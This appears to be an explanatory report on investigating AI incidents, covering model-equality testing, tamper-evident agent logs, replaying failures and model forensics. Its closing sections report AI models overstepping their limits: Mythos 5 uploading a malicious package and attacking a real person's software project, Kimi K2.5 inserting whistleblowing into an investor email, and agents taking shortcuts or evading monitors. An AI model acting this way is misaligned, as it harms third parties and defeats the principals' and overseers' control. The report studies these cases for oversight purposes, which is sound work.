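xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, as IT-Online reports. The published prompts should have given outsiders a change log, but it soon turned out to be incomplete. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this line was missing from the published history, which xAI updated by hand.

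xAI's explanation was that an update to other code had brought back old instructions, which were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A list of official prompts can easily miss text that software inserts while it is running. It is safer to ask for the full prompt that the model received, from the activity log, and compare it with the published one.

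Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 came from the software and servers that ran its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults:

- From 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.
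- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code.
- In late August, engineers removed an old workaround that had been hiding a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The software then sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration.

A customer would have needed to ask which servers and which release of the serving software had handled her request, and what had recently changed in them, because the model's name would have been correct but uninformative. Anthropic disclosed the dates, the affected models and, for the first fault, the share of traffic on each platform. It also reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users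 were affected much more often than the 0.8% average suggests.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, even though it had far more information than any customer. Its tests missed the decline, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers. Anthropic says it had no clear way to link the complaints to its recent changes, and making such links is one of the main uses of a change log.

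### Testing which model a service runs

Asking a model to identify itself is a poor way for an outsider to check a provider's claim about the model without relying on the provider's records. Cai and colleagues got models from other companies to identify themselves as Meta's LLaMA by adding one sentence to the system prompt. When they asked models for technical details such as their size, less than 5% of the answers were correct.

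It is better to compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy, which the tester runs from published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test that much later work builds on. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and the reference copy several times each, with the same settings. She then measures how similar the answers to each prompt are, for example by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. The test combines three averages:

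distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two of the service's answers match at 14, and one answer from each set match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 8, the tester mixes the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If only four of the random splits give 8 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

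Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered. Some had a hidden statistical watermark in their text. Others were quantized, with their weights stored less precisely so that they needed fewer computing resources to run. The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. When they replaced a model with a completely different one, the test detected the change every time, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it detected the change about three times in four.

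They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one company's access point to one model), through which nine companies offered four Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, but only two companies had disclosed optimisations that could change the output. An error in the settings can also cause a difference, so a difference doesn't prove that a company secretly swapped the model. Nor does it prove that the answers were worse, because the size of the difference was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on coding problems. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say that the company did not see the results before publication.

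The reference can also be a service's own earlier answers. The shoe shop could save 250 answers every month and test whether the next month's differ, even if it can't run the model itself. This would reveal many large changes but not rare faults. Anthropic's misrouting, at 0.8% of requests, would have affected only about two of the 250 answers.

#### Providers that hide a substitution

A dishonest provider can try to recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, or it can answer a random share of requests with a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues found that even without such tricks, the equality test detected when a provider had quantized a smaller model less than 20% of the time.

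*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for occasional use of a substitute model by calculating how unlikely each answer would be from the claimed model. An honest provider's settings tend to shift the whole batch of answers together, while a substitute produces individual answers that stay unusual. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of a reseller's traffic goes to a substitute, which is more useful to a customer than a pass or fail result.

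Some evidence suggests that unofficial resellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these resellers, which appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services by comparing the answers with "fingerprints" of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the fingerprint test, and three more differed substantially from the official models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that an endpoint that passes may still change later. They also don't extend the results to the other 14 services.

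#### Honest providers that fail the test

A provider can use exactly the weights it advertises and still fail a test of which model it runs, for example because it added a system prompt to a coding agent or switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an honest service that ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. With reasoning switched off, three of six existing methods, including the equality test, rejected the service every time. Another method, *AgentProv* (2026), compares which tools an agent chooses. When Lu and colleagues reimplemented it, it wrongly rejected 20% of honest services even in their default configuration.

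Collecting more data can make false accusations more common, because the difference in behaviour between permitted configurations is real. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services only with the default configuration, four times as much data raised the rate of false accusations from about 24% to 37%. They propose listing the permitted configurations in advance and rejecting the provider's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method caught 97% of substitutes on average. It had the most trouble detecting blends of the advertised model and a closely related one.

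"False accusation" is a fair term if a customer only wants to know whether she got the weights she paid for. For an incident investigator, however, switching off the reasoning creates a new system version, which may fail in new ways. The investigator would want to know about such a change, and a pass from CertClaim would not rule it out.

#### Closed models

Outsiders can't run their own copy of a closed model, so they have to get reference answers from the provider's service. Comparing against those answers can reveal that a reseller's version differs from the official one, but it can't show that the official service runs the version an auditor examined. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that outside auditors typically see only a fixed user interface and can't control sampling or access internal logs. It tries to identify the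 model from the summaries of its reasoning that users can see.

A cooperative provider can make checking much more precise. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a number called the seed determines the random part. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare the overall distribution of answers from checks that use a shared seed. With the same seed, a reference copy of the model should make nearly the same choices as the service, so a checker can compare their answers word by word. Cai and colleagues see promise in secure hardware that can confirm which model it is running, but providers would have to adopt it.

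None of these tests can establish today which version answered a customer on 3 March, unless somebody saved enough answers at the time.

### When a change makes an audit stale

The EU's AI Act and US medical-device law are both meant to separate changes that need a new assessment from those that don't. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

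The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For instance, a plan might allow a company to retrain its fracture-detection model on X-rays from new scanners, provided the model still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images.

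Both approaches reward planning, but the American one is easier for an outsider to check, because she can look up whether the change was in the plan and whether the model reached 95%. Under the European definition, if a change was not in the original assessment, somebody has to judge whether it affects compliance, and the provider has a reason to conclude that it doesn't.

A plan made in advance can only catch problems that its tests measure, though. Neither law required a new assessment of the GPT-4o update, but a change plan based on OpenAI's usual tests would probably have allowed the update, because the results looked good and no test measured sycophancy.

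Most deployers, including the shoe shop, have no such rule. They could reasonably treat an audit finding as out of date after any change that could plausibly alter it, until somebody repeats the relevant tests. If an auditor found in January that the assistant quoted the returns policy correctly, a new model snapshot or an edited returns page would be reason to test again, but a new card-number filter would hardly matter. The auditor should also repeat the tests at regular intervals, because small changes can combine badly, as they seem to have done in GPT-4o.

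### How long the deployer and provider keep retired versions

Investigators may need to run an old version again to find out why it failed. Ezell and colleagues say investigators may also need the same runtime environment as in the incident. A company has good reason to withdraw a faulty version quickly, but if it deletes the version too, it destroys evidence. Outsiders should therefore ask separately when customers lost access to a version and when, if ever, the company will delete it.

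Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But weights alone aren't always enough to reproduce a fault. The compiler bug in Anthropic's servers appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, and its behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. An investigator who ran the same weights on other software might never have seen it.

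The shop can keep its old prompts, settings, policy pages and scaffolding at little cost, but it depends on the provider to keep the model. If the shop keeps its activity logs for two years and the provider deletes the model snapshot after one, an investigator in the second year can read what the assistant received but can't test how that model responds to it. The shop should ask the provider to keep the snapshot for at least as long as the shop keeps its logs, and to agree in advance who may run it after it is retired.

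## Whether the records can be trusted

Keeping logs for years is of little use if nobody can rely on them. An outsider may doubt a log for three reasons, and each needs its own check.

| Doubt | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The log is incomplete. | The software never recorded some of the conversations. | Look in the log for events known from another source. |
| Somebody altered the log. | An employee changed "60 days" to "30 days" after the complaint. | Recalculate the log's codes and compare the latest with a copy held elsewhere. |
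| An entry was false from the start. | The software recorded that a person had approved the reply, but nobody had. | Compare the entry with a record that the AI system can't write or edit. |

### Is anything missing?

A log can look orderly and still have gaps. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the log was missing tool calls that the model had made. The scaffolding refuses certain replies, such as those with several tool calls at once, and it logged neither the replies nor the refusals. The researchers noticed only because they kept a second record.

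Financial auditors look for gaps in a company's books by tracing. They take events they know about from other sources and look for each one in the books. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends the same for agents' logs. Suppose the shoe shop's web host keeps its own record of every chat session. An outsider gets a copy of the shop's log, then picks 100 sessions at random from the host's records and looks for each in the log. She should get the copy before anyone at the shop knows which sessions she will pick.

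If she finds all 100, she can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of sessions are missing. This is the same rule of thumb that applied to counting incidents, and it is easy to derive. If a share *m* of sessions is missing, each random pick has a chance of 1 − m of being in the log, so the chance of finding all *n* is (1 − m)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *m* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

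(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

m ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − m) is close to −m when m is small

For n = 100 this gives 3%, and the exact answer is 2.95%. Three percent may still be too much, because 3% of the shop's 52,000 conversations is 1,560, which could include all 42 wrong promises. To get the limit down to one in 1,000, she would have to check 3,000 sessions and find none missing. If she checked 100 and one was missing, the limit would rise to about 4.7%.

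The calculation assumes that a session missing from the shop's log is as likely as any other to appear in the host's records. If the log and the host's records were on the same server and it failed for an afternoon, both would be missing that afternoon's sessions, and every sampled session could still be in the log. Customer complaints would also be a poor source, because staff may have deliberately saved those conversations.

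She can also trace in the other direction, from the log to the host's records, to check that the logged conversations took place. A mismatch in either direction needs an explanation before she counts it as an error. In Zhao's invented teaching case, an agent's log contains three emails but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The log may have dropped one, the agent may have sent one by an unlogged route, or a person may have used the agent's account. Clocks can also cause false mismatches because, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, they may differ between parts of an agent system. Matching the records is easier if both give each event the same identifier.

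### Has anyone changed it?

Careful reading does not reliably detect alterations. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 agent records and showed the originals and altered copies separately to three AI models and a panel of people. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but 42% of the originals. The people, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

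A hash chain is much more reliable. It uses hashes, the same kind of short code that can identify a model's weights, and links them together:

1. The software starts from a fixed value that everybody knows.
2. It calculates the first entry's code from that value and the entry.
3. It calculates each later code from the new entry and the previous code.
4. To check the log, an outsider repeats the calculation and compares her codes with the stored ones.

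In a toy version simple enough to check by hand, the software multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting code is 100 and the first entry is 3, so the first code is 100 × 7 + 3 = 703. The last column shows the codes if somebody changes the second entry from 60 to 30.

| Entry | Number | Code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
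| 1. Messages received from the customer | 3 | 703 | 703 |
| 2. Days allowed by the returns page | 60 | 981 | 951 |
| 3. Days promised in the reply | 60 | 927 | 717 |

If the stored codes are still 703, 981 and 927, the outsider will calculate 951 for the second entry, see 981 in the log and know that something is wrong there. The recalculated third code will also differ from the stored one, although nobody touched the third entry, because it depends on the second code. Unlike this toy rule, the functions used in real systems, such as SHA-256, produce far longer codes and are designed to make it infeasible to find a different entry with the same code.

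The chain is not enough by itself, because anyone who controls the whole log can also recalculate the codes. The altered log would be consistent, but it would end in 717. If the shop had sent 927 to its auditor on the evening of 3 March, the auditor would see the mismatch. The latest code therefore has to be kept somewhere the shop can't change it. One code covers every earlier entry, so the shop could email it to the auditor each evening.

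*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested how much each layer of protection adds, using a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. With only a chain of codes, each depending on the entries before it, the checker found edits and deletions at nine of the ten places tested. It missed changes to the last entry, because no later code depends on it. It also couldn't tell which of two internally consistent versions of a log was the original. With additional codes for batches of entries, and copies of those codes stored elsewhere, it detected every change. Entries made since the last copy was stored remain unprotected. If an agent takes one action a second and the software stores a copy elsewhere after every 100 actions, that is at most about 100 seconds of entries.

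#### Signatures and outside timestamps

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the shop signs its log, it can't easily deny later that it supplied that version. But the shop could also sign an altered log, so a signature doesn't prove that the log is the original.

An outside timestamp deals with this better. The shop sends its latest code to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result without ever receiving the conversations. The timestamp shows that the log existed in that form by that time, but not that the times inside the log are right. A timestamp from 4 March, but not one from April, would be good evidence that nobody altered the entry about the boots after the complaint on 12 March.

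Companies can also store the codes in a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, or on a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions that if the operator runs an append-only log, others must still trust the operator. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the main advantage of a public blockchain is that the two sides in a dispute needn't have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the two sides already agree on an auditor.

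*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way for a deployer that has to delete customers' data to keep an unbroken chain of records. The chain covers codes for the contents instead of the contents, so the company can erase old conversations and still verify the chain. An investigator could then confirm that an event took place and what the system decided, but could no longer read the conversation.

### A prototype and its costs

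Ojewale and colleagues built a small version of such a log in January 2026, as part of their proposal for audit trails. Their design has three layers:

- **Capture:** small programs attached to the training, deployment and serving software report each event. Staff enter approvals and exceptions with a separate tool.
- **Store:** the software adds each event to the end of a file, with its time, identifiers and a SHA-256 code that depends on the previous one.
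- **Use:** a checker recalculates the chain and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch is. An auditor can then filter the events by model, dataset or deployment.

For each live request, the prototype stores codes for the request and response, with at most a short preview of the text. This protects privacy, but an investigator would need to get the full text from somewhere else to know what the shop's assistant had received.

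The evidence that the design works is thin. Ojewale and colleagues provide working code, a sample log and two imagined cases. They describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements of speed, storage or detection. They write that an auditor can use the chain to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the log. That claim is too strong for the prototype, which keeps no copy of its codes elsewhere, so if someone deleted the last ten entries, the rest would still pass the check. The paper suggests outside timestamps as an improvement.

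The full system needs little computing time or storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' main test, it typically took about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. If each of the shop's 52,000 conversations produced ten such events, the whole log would need about 25 seconds of computing time and 270 megabytes. Events that contained whole documents would take more space. The researchers also estimated that recording the codes on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, at one code per 100 events.

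*AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its software recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. This chained recording took 93 times as long as adding entries to a plain list, which is extremely fast. A language model usually takes far longer to produce a single reply than the software takes to record it. A deployer that says tamper-evident logs are too slow should therefore have measurements to support this.

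### Was it true when somebody wrote it?

A hash chain protects a false entry just as well as a true one. Dai and colleagues showed this by adding a chain to the scaffolding of aider, another programming agent, and making the scaffolding write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check all 28 times. Signatures and timestamps wouldn't have helped either, because nobody had changed the records after the scaffolding wrote them.

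The best protection is a second record, written by a component that the AI system can't edit. For an agent that sends email, this could be the mail gateway that every message has to pass through. The agent shouldn't have the password to the gateway's log, and it is safer to run the gateway on a different machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that if an attacker takes over the agent's computer, no later entry written on it is trustworthy.

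Dai and colleagues tested this approach too. They kept a separate record of everything that passed between the scaffolding and the model, then compared the two records automatically. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers had fixed the comparison rules before those records existed, which makes the result more convincing. But the runs were short programming tasks in a controlled environment, and each altered record had only one change.

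Few agents seem to come with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Dai and colleagues used an AI model to examine 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that kept one. A second model from another company gave the same result. A deployer can add a separate record, but will probably have to do so deliberately.

#### Disproving a claim is easier than proving it

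Zhao gives the example of a firm that claims "a person approves every external email". Its policy requires approvals to go through a separate server. On 6 March the firm's agent sends an email, and the agent's log contains a confirmation from the user in the agent's own chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's records for the period are complete, this one email disproves the claim that the firm followed its policy. If the records for the hour when the email was sent are lost, the right verdict is "undecidable", because they may have included an approval.

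It is much harder to show that a person approved every email the agent sent in March. If the agent had sent one more email without approval and not logged it, its log would be identical, however well the firm had signed and timestamped it. Only a record that would have contained the extra email can show whether it was sent. Even then, a genuine approval doesn't show that the person understood what they were approving.

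The firm's own staff may also control the mail gateway, so an outsider who distrusts the firm as well as its agent needs records from third parties. In the boots case, the customer may have a screenshot of the promise, and the provider may have a copy of what the shop's software sent to the model. The provider's copies can be very good evidence. In the test by Dai and colleagues, the provider's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' separate record exactly.

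### Logging standards

By late September 2026, two standards on AI system logging were nearly final. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. The international standard had reached the final-draft stage by June and was still there when Zhao checked. The European draft was out for comment in May and awaiting approval on 29 September.

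VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes an earlier draft of the international standard. Under that draft, systems would log routine operation, automated monitoring and human interventions. When something fails, the log would include the error, any retries and fallbacks, and the steps taken to recover. The draft also calls for rules on who can read, write or delete logs, which an outsider could ask to see. It doesn't prescribe a fixed format, so two companies could follow it and still produce logs that are hard to compare.

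CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European draft, has sections on storage, retention and log protection. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so a deployer may depend on its provider to follow it. A company might also cite EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first published standard supporting the AI Act. That standard covers quality management systems, so following it is not evidence that a particular log is complete or unaltered.

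A draft on AI agents' identities from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, also requires tamper-evident logs. Zhao points out that the draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient, so a company could follow it and have a well-protected log that doesn't show where an email went. Zhao wants guidance to go further and have each deployer name a second writer for every type of consequential action, then routinely compare the two records. To limit the loss of privacy, the second record would contain only the fields needed for the comparison.

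## Finding the cause of an incident from the answers

Even a complete and unaltered log records only what happened, so an investigator still has to work out why. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to summarise patients' records for doctors. Three days after an update, the tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary. A doctor prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient develops hives.

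The investigator first combines the hospital's answers about the incident, the inputs, the failure handling and the versions into one timeline:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October, 06:00 | Version 12 of the tool replaces version 11. It has a new model and a new line in the system prompt that limits summaries to 150 words. | Version record |
| 8 October, 09:12 | The tool retrieves the patient's 40-page record. | Activity log |
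| 09:13 | The tool produces a summary that doesn't mention the allergy. | Activity log |
| 09:14 | The doctor approves the summary after 25 seconds. | Review log |
| 10:05 | The doctor prescribes amoxicillin. | Prescribing system |
| 11:30 | A nurse notices the hives and reports them. | Incident report |
| 15:20 | The hospital goes back to version 11. | Change log |

The update may have caused the failure, but the timing is weak evidence that it did. If the supplier updates the tool every month, nearly a quarter of all failures will occur within a week of an update even if the updates have no effect.

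### Listing the possible causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three groups, borrowing from methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
- Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use, such as an ambiguous task, a tool that is unavailable or a web page with false information.
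- Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does with its inputs. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to classify behaviour and don't assume that a model thinks as people do. The hospital's tool might have missed the allergy, treated an old reaction as out of date, or ranked the allergy below other facts when space was short. These errors look the same in the finished summary.

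An incident can have system, contextual and cognitive causes at once, because system and contextual factors make cognitive errors more likely. The three groups are still useful because investigators can use different records to check for each. A copy of the retrieved data can reveal a contextual factor, and a change log can reveal a system factor. The model's written reasoning and its responses may provide evidence about all three.

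| Possible cause | Group | Record that tests it | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source data lacked the allergy. | Contextual | The record as the tool retrieved it | The allergy is on page 31. |
| The scaffolding cut the text short. | System | The scaffolding log and the model's full input | All 40 pages reached the model. |
| The new model is worse at this task. | System | The change log, then a replay | The model changed on 5 October. |
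| The new prompt leaves too little room. | System | The prompts from before and after, then a replay | The 150-word limit is new. |
| The reviewer was in a hurry. | None of the three, strictly | The review log | The doctor took 25 seconds. |

An investigator can use the logs to rule out the first two causes in a few minutes. The hurried review can't have caused the tool to omit the allergy, but it may be why nobody caught the omission. The review doesn't fit neatly into a framework built around the agent, so an investigator who relied only on the three groups might forget to ask about it.

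### Replaying the case

To test the remaining two causes, the investigator runs the patient's record through the tool again, 200 times with version 12 and 200 times with version 11. Version 12 omits the allergy 12 times and version 11 omits it once.

There were 13 failures. If the two versions were equally likely to fail, each failure would be about equally likely to come from either one. The chance of a split of 12 to 1 or more uneven, in either direction, would then be about 28 in 8,192, or 0.0034. Fisher's exact test, which takes account of the 200 replays of each version, gives a p-value of about 0.003.

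This is good evidence that version 12 omits the allergy more often than version 11 when summarising this record under these conditions. The p-value is the chance of a result this lopsided if the update made no difference. The chance that the update made no difference is a separate quantity, which also depends on the other evidence.

Version 12's true failure rate on this record could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%, and its rate on other patients' records could be quite different. The update probably caused this omission, because version 12 failed 12 times as often as version 11, but the investigator can't be certain, since version 11 sometimes fails too. The update changed both the model and the prompt, and the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

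To find out, she changes one at a time:

| Model | Prompt | Omissions in 200 replays |
|---|---|---|
| New | New | 12 |
| New | Old | 2 |
| Old | New | 11 |
| Old | Old | 1 |

Restoring the old prompt removes most of the failures (p ≈ 0.01), while restoring the old model makes hardly any difference, so the word limit is the likely cause. The new model might still be slightly worse, since 200 replays are too few to detect a small effect.

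She should read the failed summaries before counting them, because a summary left blank by a server error would also count as omitting the allergy. UK AISI found a similar problem when it analysed 6,390 transcripts of AI agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. One model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so its low score was a poor measure of its skill.

#### When causes interact

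Real causes may be harder to separate. Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. A document in the company's files revealed that its main client, in Myanmar, used its product for mass surveillance. The model blew the whistle in 65% of runs, for example by adding its concerns to the email. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling content, the rate fell to 35%. It fell to about 3% only when they removed several factors together.

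Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but it lowered the rate once several other factors were gone. An investigator who had tested only the country change would have wrongly ruled it out. This may also happen outside experiments. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o's flattery was that several changes may have done damage only in combination.

Changing only one thing can also be hard. If the hospital's investigator deletes the word limit, the summaries become longer, and she can't tell whether the length or the instruction to be brief mattered. She could test this by raising the limit to 300 words.

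### Why identical inputs give different outputs

The replays would be simpler if the tool always gave the same summary of the same record. Engineers can remove the randomness in a model's word choice by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always take the highest-scoring word. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still give varying answers at this setting. *The Unseen Variable* recounts that in the lab's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts.

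The remaining variation comes largely from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

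Services process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the model adds numbers in its calculations. *CoRun* (2026) calls this a major source of variation, which can change the text even when the user fixes the settings and the random seed. A tiny change in two words' scores can change which word ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. Some models also send each word to one of several specialised parts, and *DiFR* notes that the choice of part can depend on the other requests in the batch.

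*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes variation caused by changes in the batch from variation that occurs even when the batch stays the same, and says the source of the second kind is uncommon when modern language models run. The hospital's tool may therefore have produced its faulty summary partly because of other users' requests to the same server at 09:13, and the hospital is unlikely to have a record of those requests.

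Engineers can make the calculation independent of the batch, but this makes the model run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a program for running models. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed an exactly repeatable answer cut the whole batch's speed by 56%. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may be why engineers mostly use this mode for debugging and verification rather than live services.

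*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) deals with implementations that each give the same result every time but disagree with each other. So a supplier that replays the case on different software could consistently get an answer that the hospital's version would never have given.

If the supplier runs the record once and gets a summary that includes the allergy, this shows very little about whether the tool is sound, because version 12 included the allergy in 94% of replays. Repeating the run 200 times in a fully repeatable mode with the same seed would not help either, because it would produce the same summary each time. The investigator needs a different seed for each replay, and ideally the same kind of server as on the day of the incident.

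### How many replays are enough

Rare failures need far more replays. As with missing log entries, a rule of thumb is to divide three by the failure rate to get the number of replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If a tool fails once in 1,000 uses, that is about 3,000 replays, and 200 replays would have only an 18% chance of showing the failure. A hospital that produces 300 summaries a day would have about two such failures a week, so 200 replays without a failure are not a good reason for reassurance.

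The choice of records matters as much as the number. Running one patient's record through the tool 3,000 times shows how often it fails on that record. To learn how often the tool omits allergies in general, the investigator should use records from 3,000 different patients, chosen at random from those whose records list an allergy.

### Was it a mistake?

Few people would suspect the hospital's tool of omitting the allergy on purpose. Whether the system acted deliberately is a more serious question when an agent breaks into a company's database or disables a monitor. Clearer instructions may be enough if the agent misunderstood the original ones, but an agent that understood them and went ahead anyway may also find a way around the next safeguard.

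Investigating such cases is called model forensics. *Model Incrimination* proposes that the investigator read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted, then test them by changing the prompt or the environment. Nobody can look up the true motive, so the paper's standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments.

With this method, the researchers concluded that the model Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because it was inclined towards less effort. They were much less sure whether it thought it was acting against the user's wishes. They found no sign that it did, but their tests might have missed one.

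#### What the model writes about its reasons

Suppose the hospital's tool had written, "The chart already displays allergies, so the summary can leave this one out." This would be a useful lead, which the investigator could test by replaying the case with a note that the chart does not display allergies. If the tool still omitted the allergy in 6% of replays, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

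In the whistleblowing experiment, the reasons Kimi K2.5 gave most often were not the ones that had the most effect. Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that it had accidentally exposed about 8% of models' reasoning to the system that assigns rewards in training. A model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not that reasoning reflects what the model goes on to do.

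In one of the incidents that began in Irregular's faulty tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The company corrected this conclusion in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what the model wrote about its beliefs.

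The company had by then edited the transcript at several points and let the model continue. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It went on with the plan in about 45% of runs with or without the evidence. If its belief about whether the internet was real had been driving the behaviour, that rate should have changed too.

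Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found something similar in the British incident, in which the same model tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project. They edited the summary of the model's earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. Once they had added about four, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

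Asking a model what it would do, or whether an action is harmful, is a poor substitute for replaying the incident. The answers also depend on the question's wording and supposed audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when Anthropic presented the question as a private note.

Some edits did change the model's behaviour. When one line in Anthropic's test stated explicitly that a server was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. The position of information may therefore matter as much as its content, so an investigator should vary both.

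#### How far the evidence goes

Some researchers think intent is easier to establish. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that when a model cheats at a game repeatedly, and its reasoning acknowledges the rules beforehand, the cheating is deliberate. The acknowledgement is good evidence of intent. Repetition is weaker evidence because, although it makes chance unlikely, a model that had misunderstood a rule would also break it repeatedly.

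The Mythos 5 case doesn't fit either description well. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The company also searched the model's training for the origin of the bias but could not identify a single root cause. An investigation can therefore establish which change in circumstances stops a behaviour without finding out why the model behaves that way.

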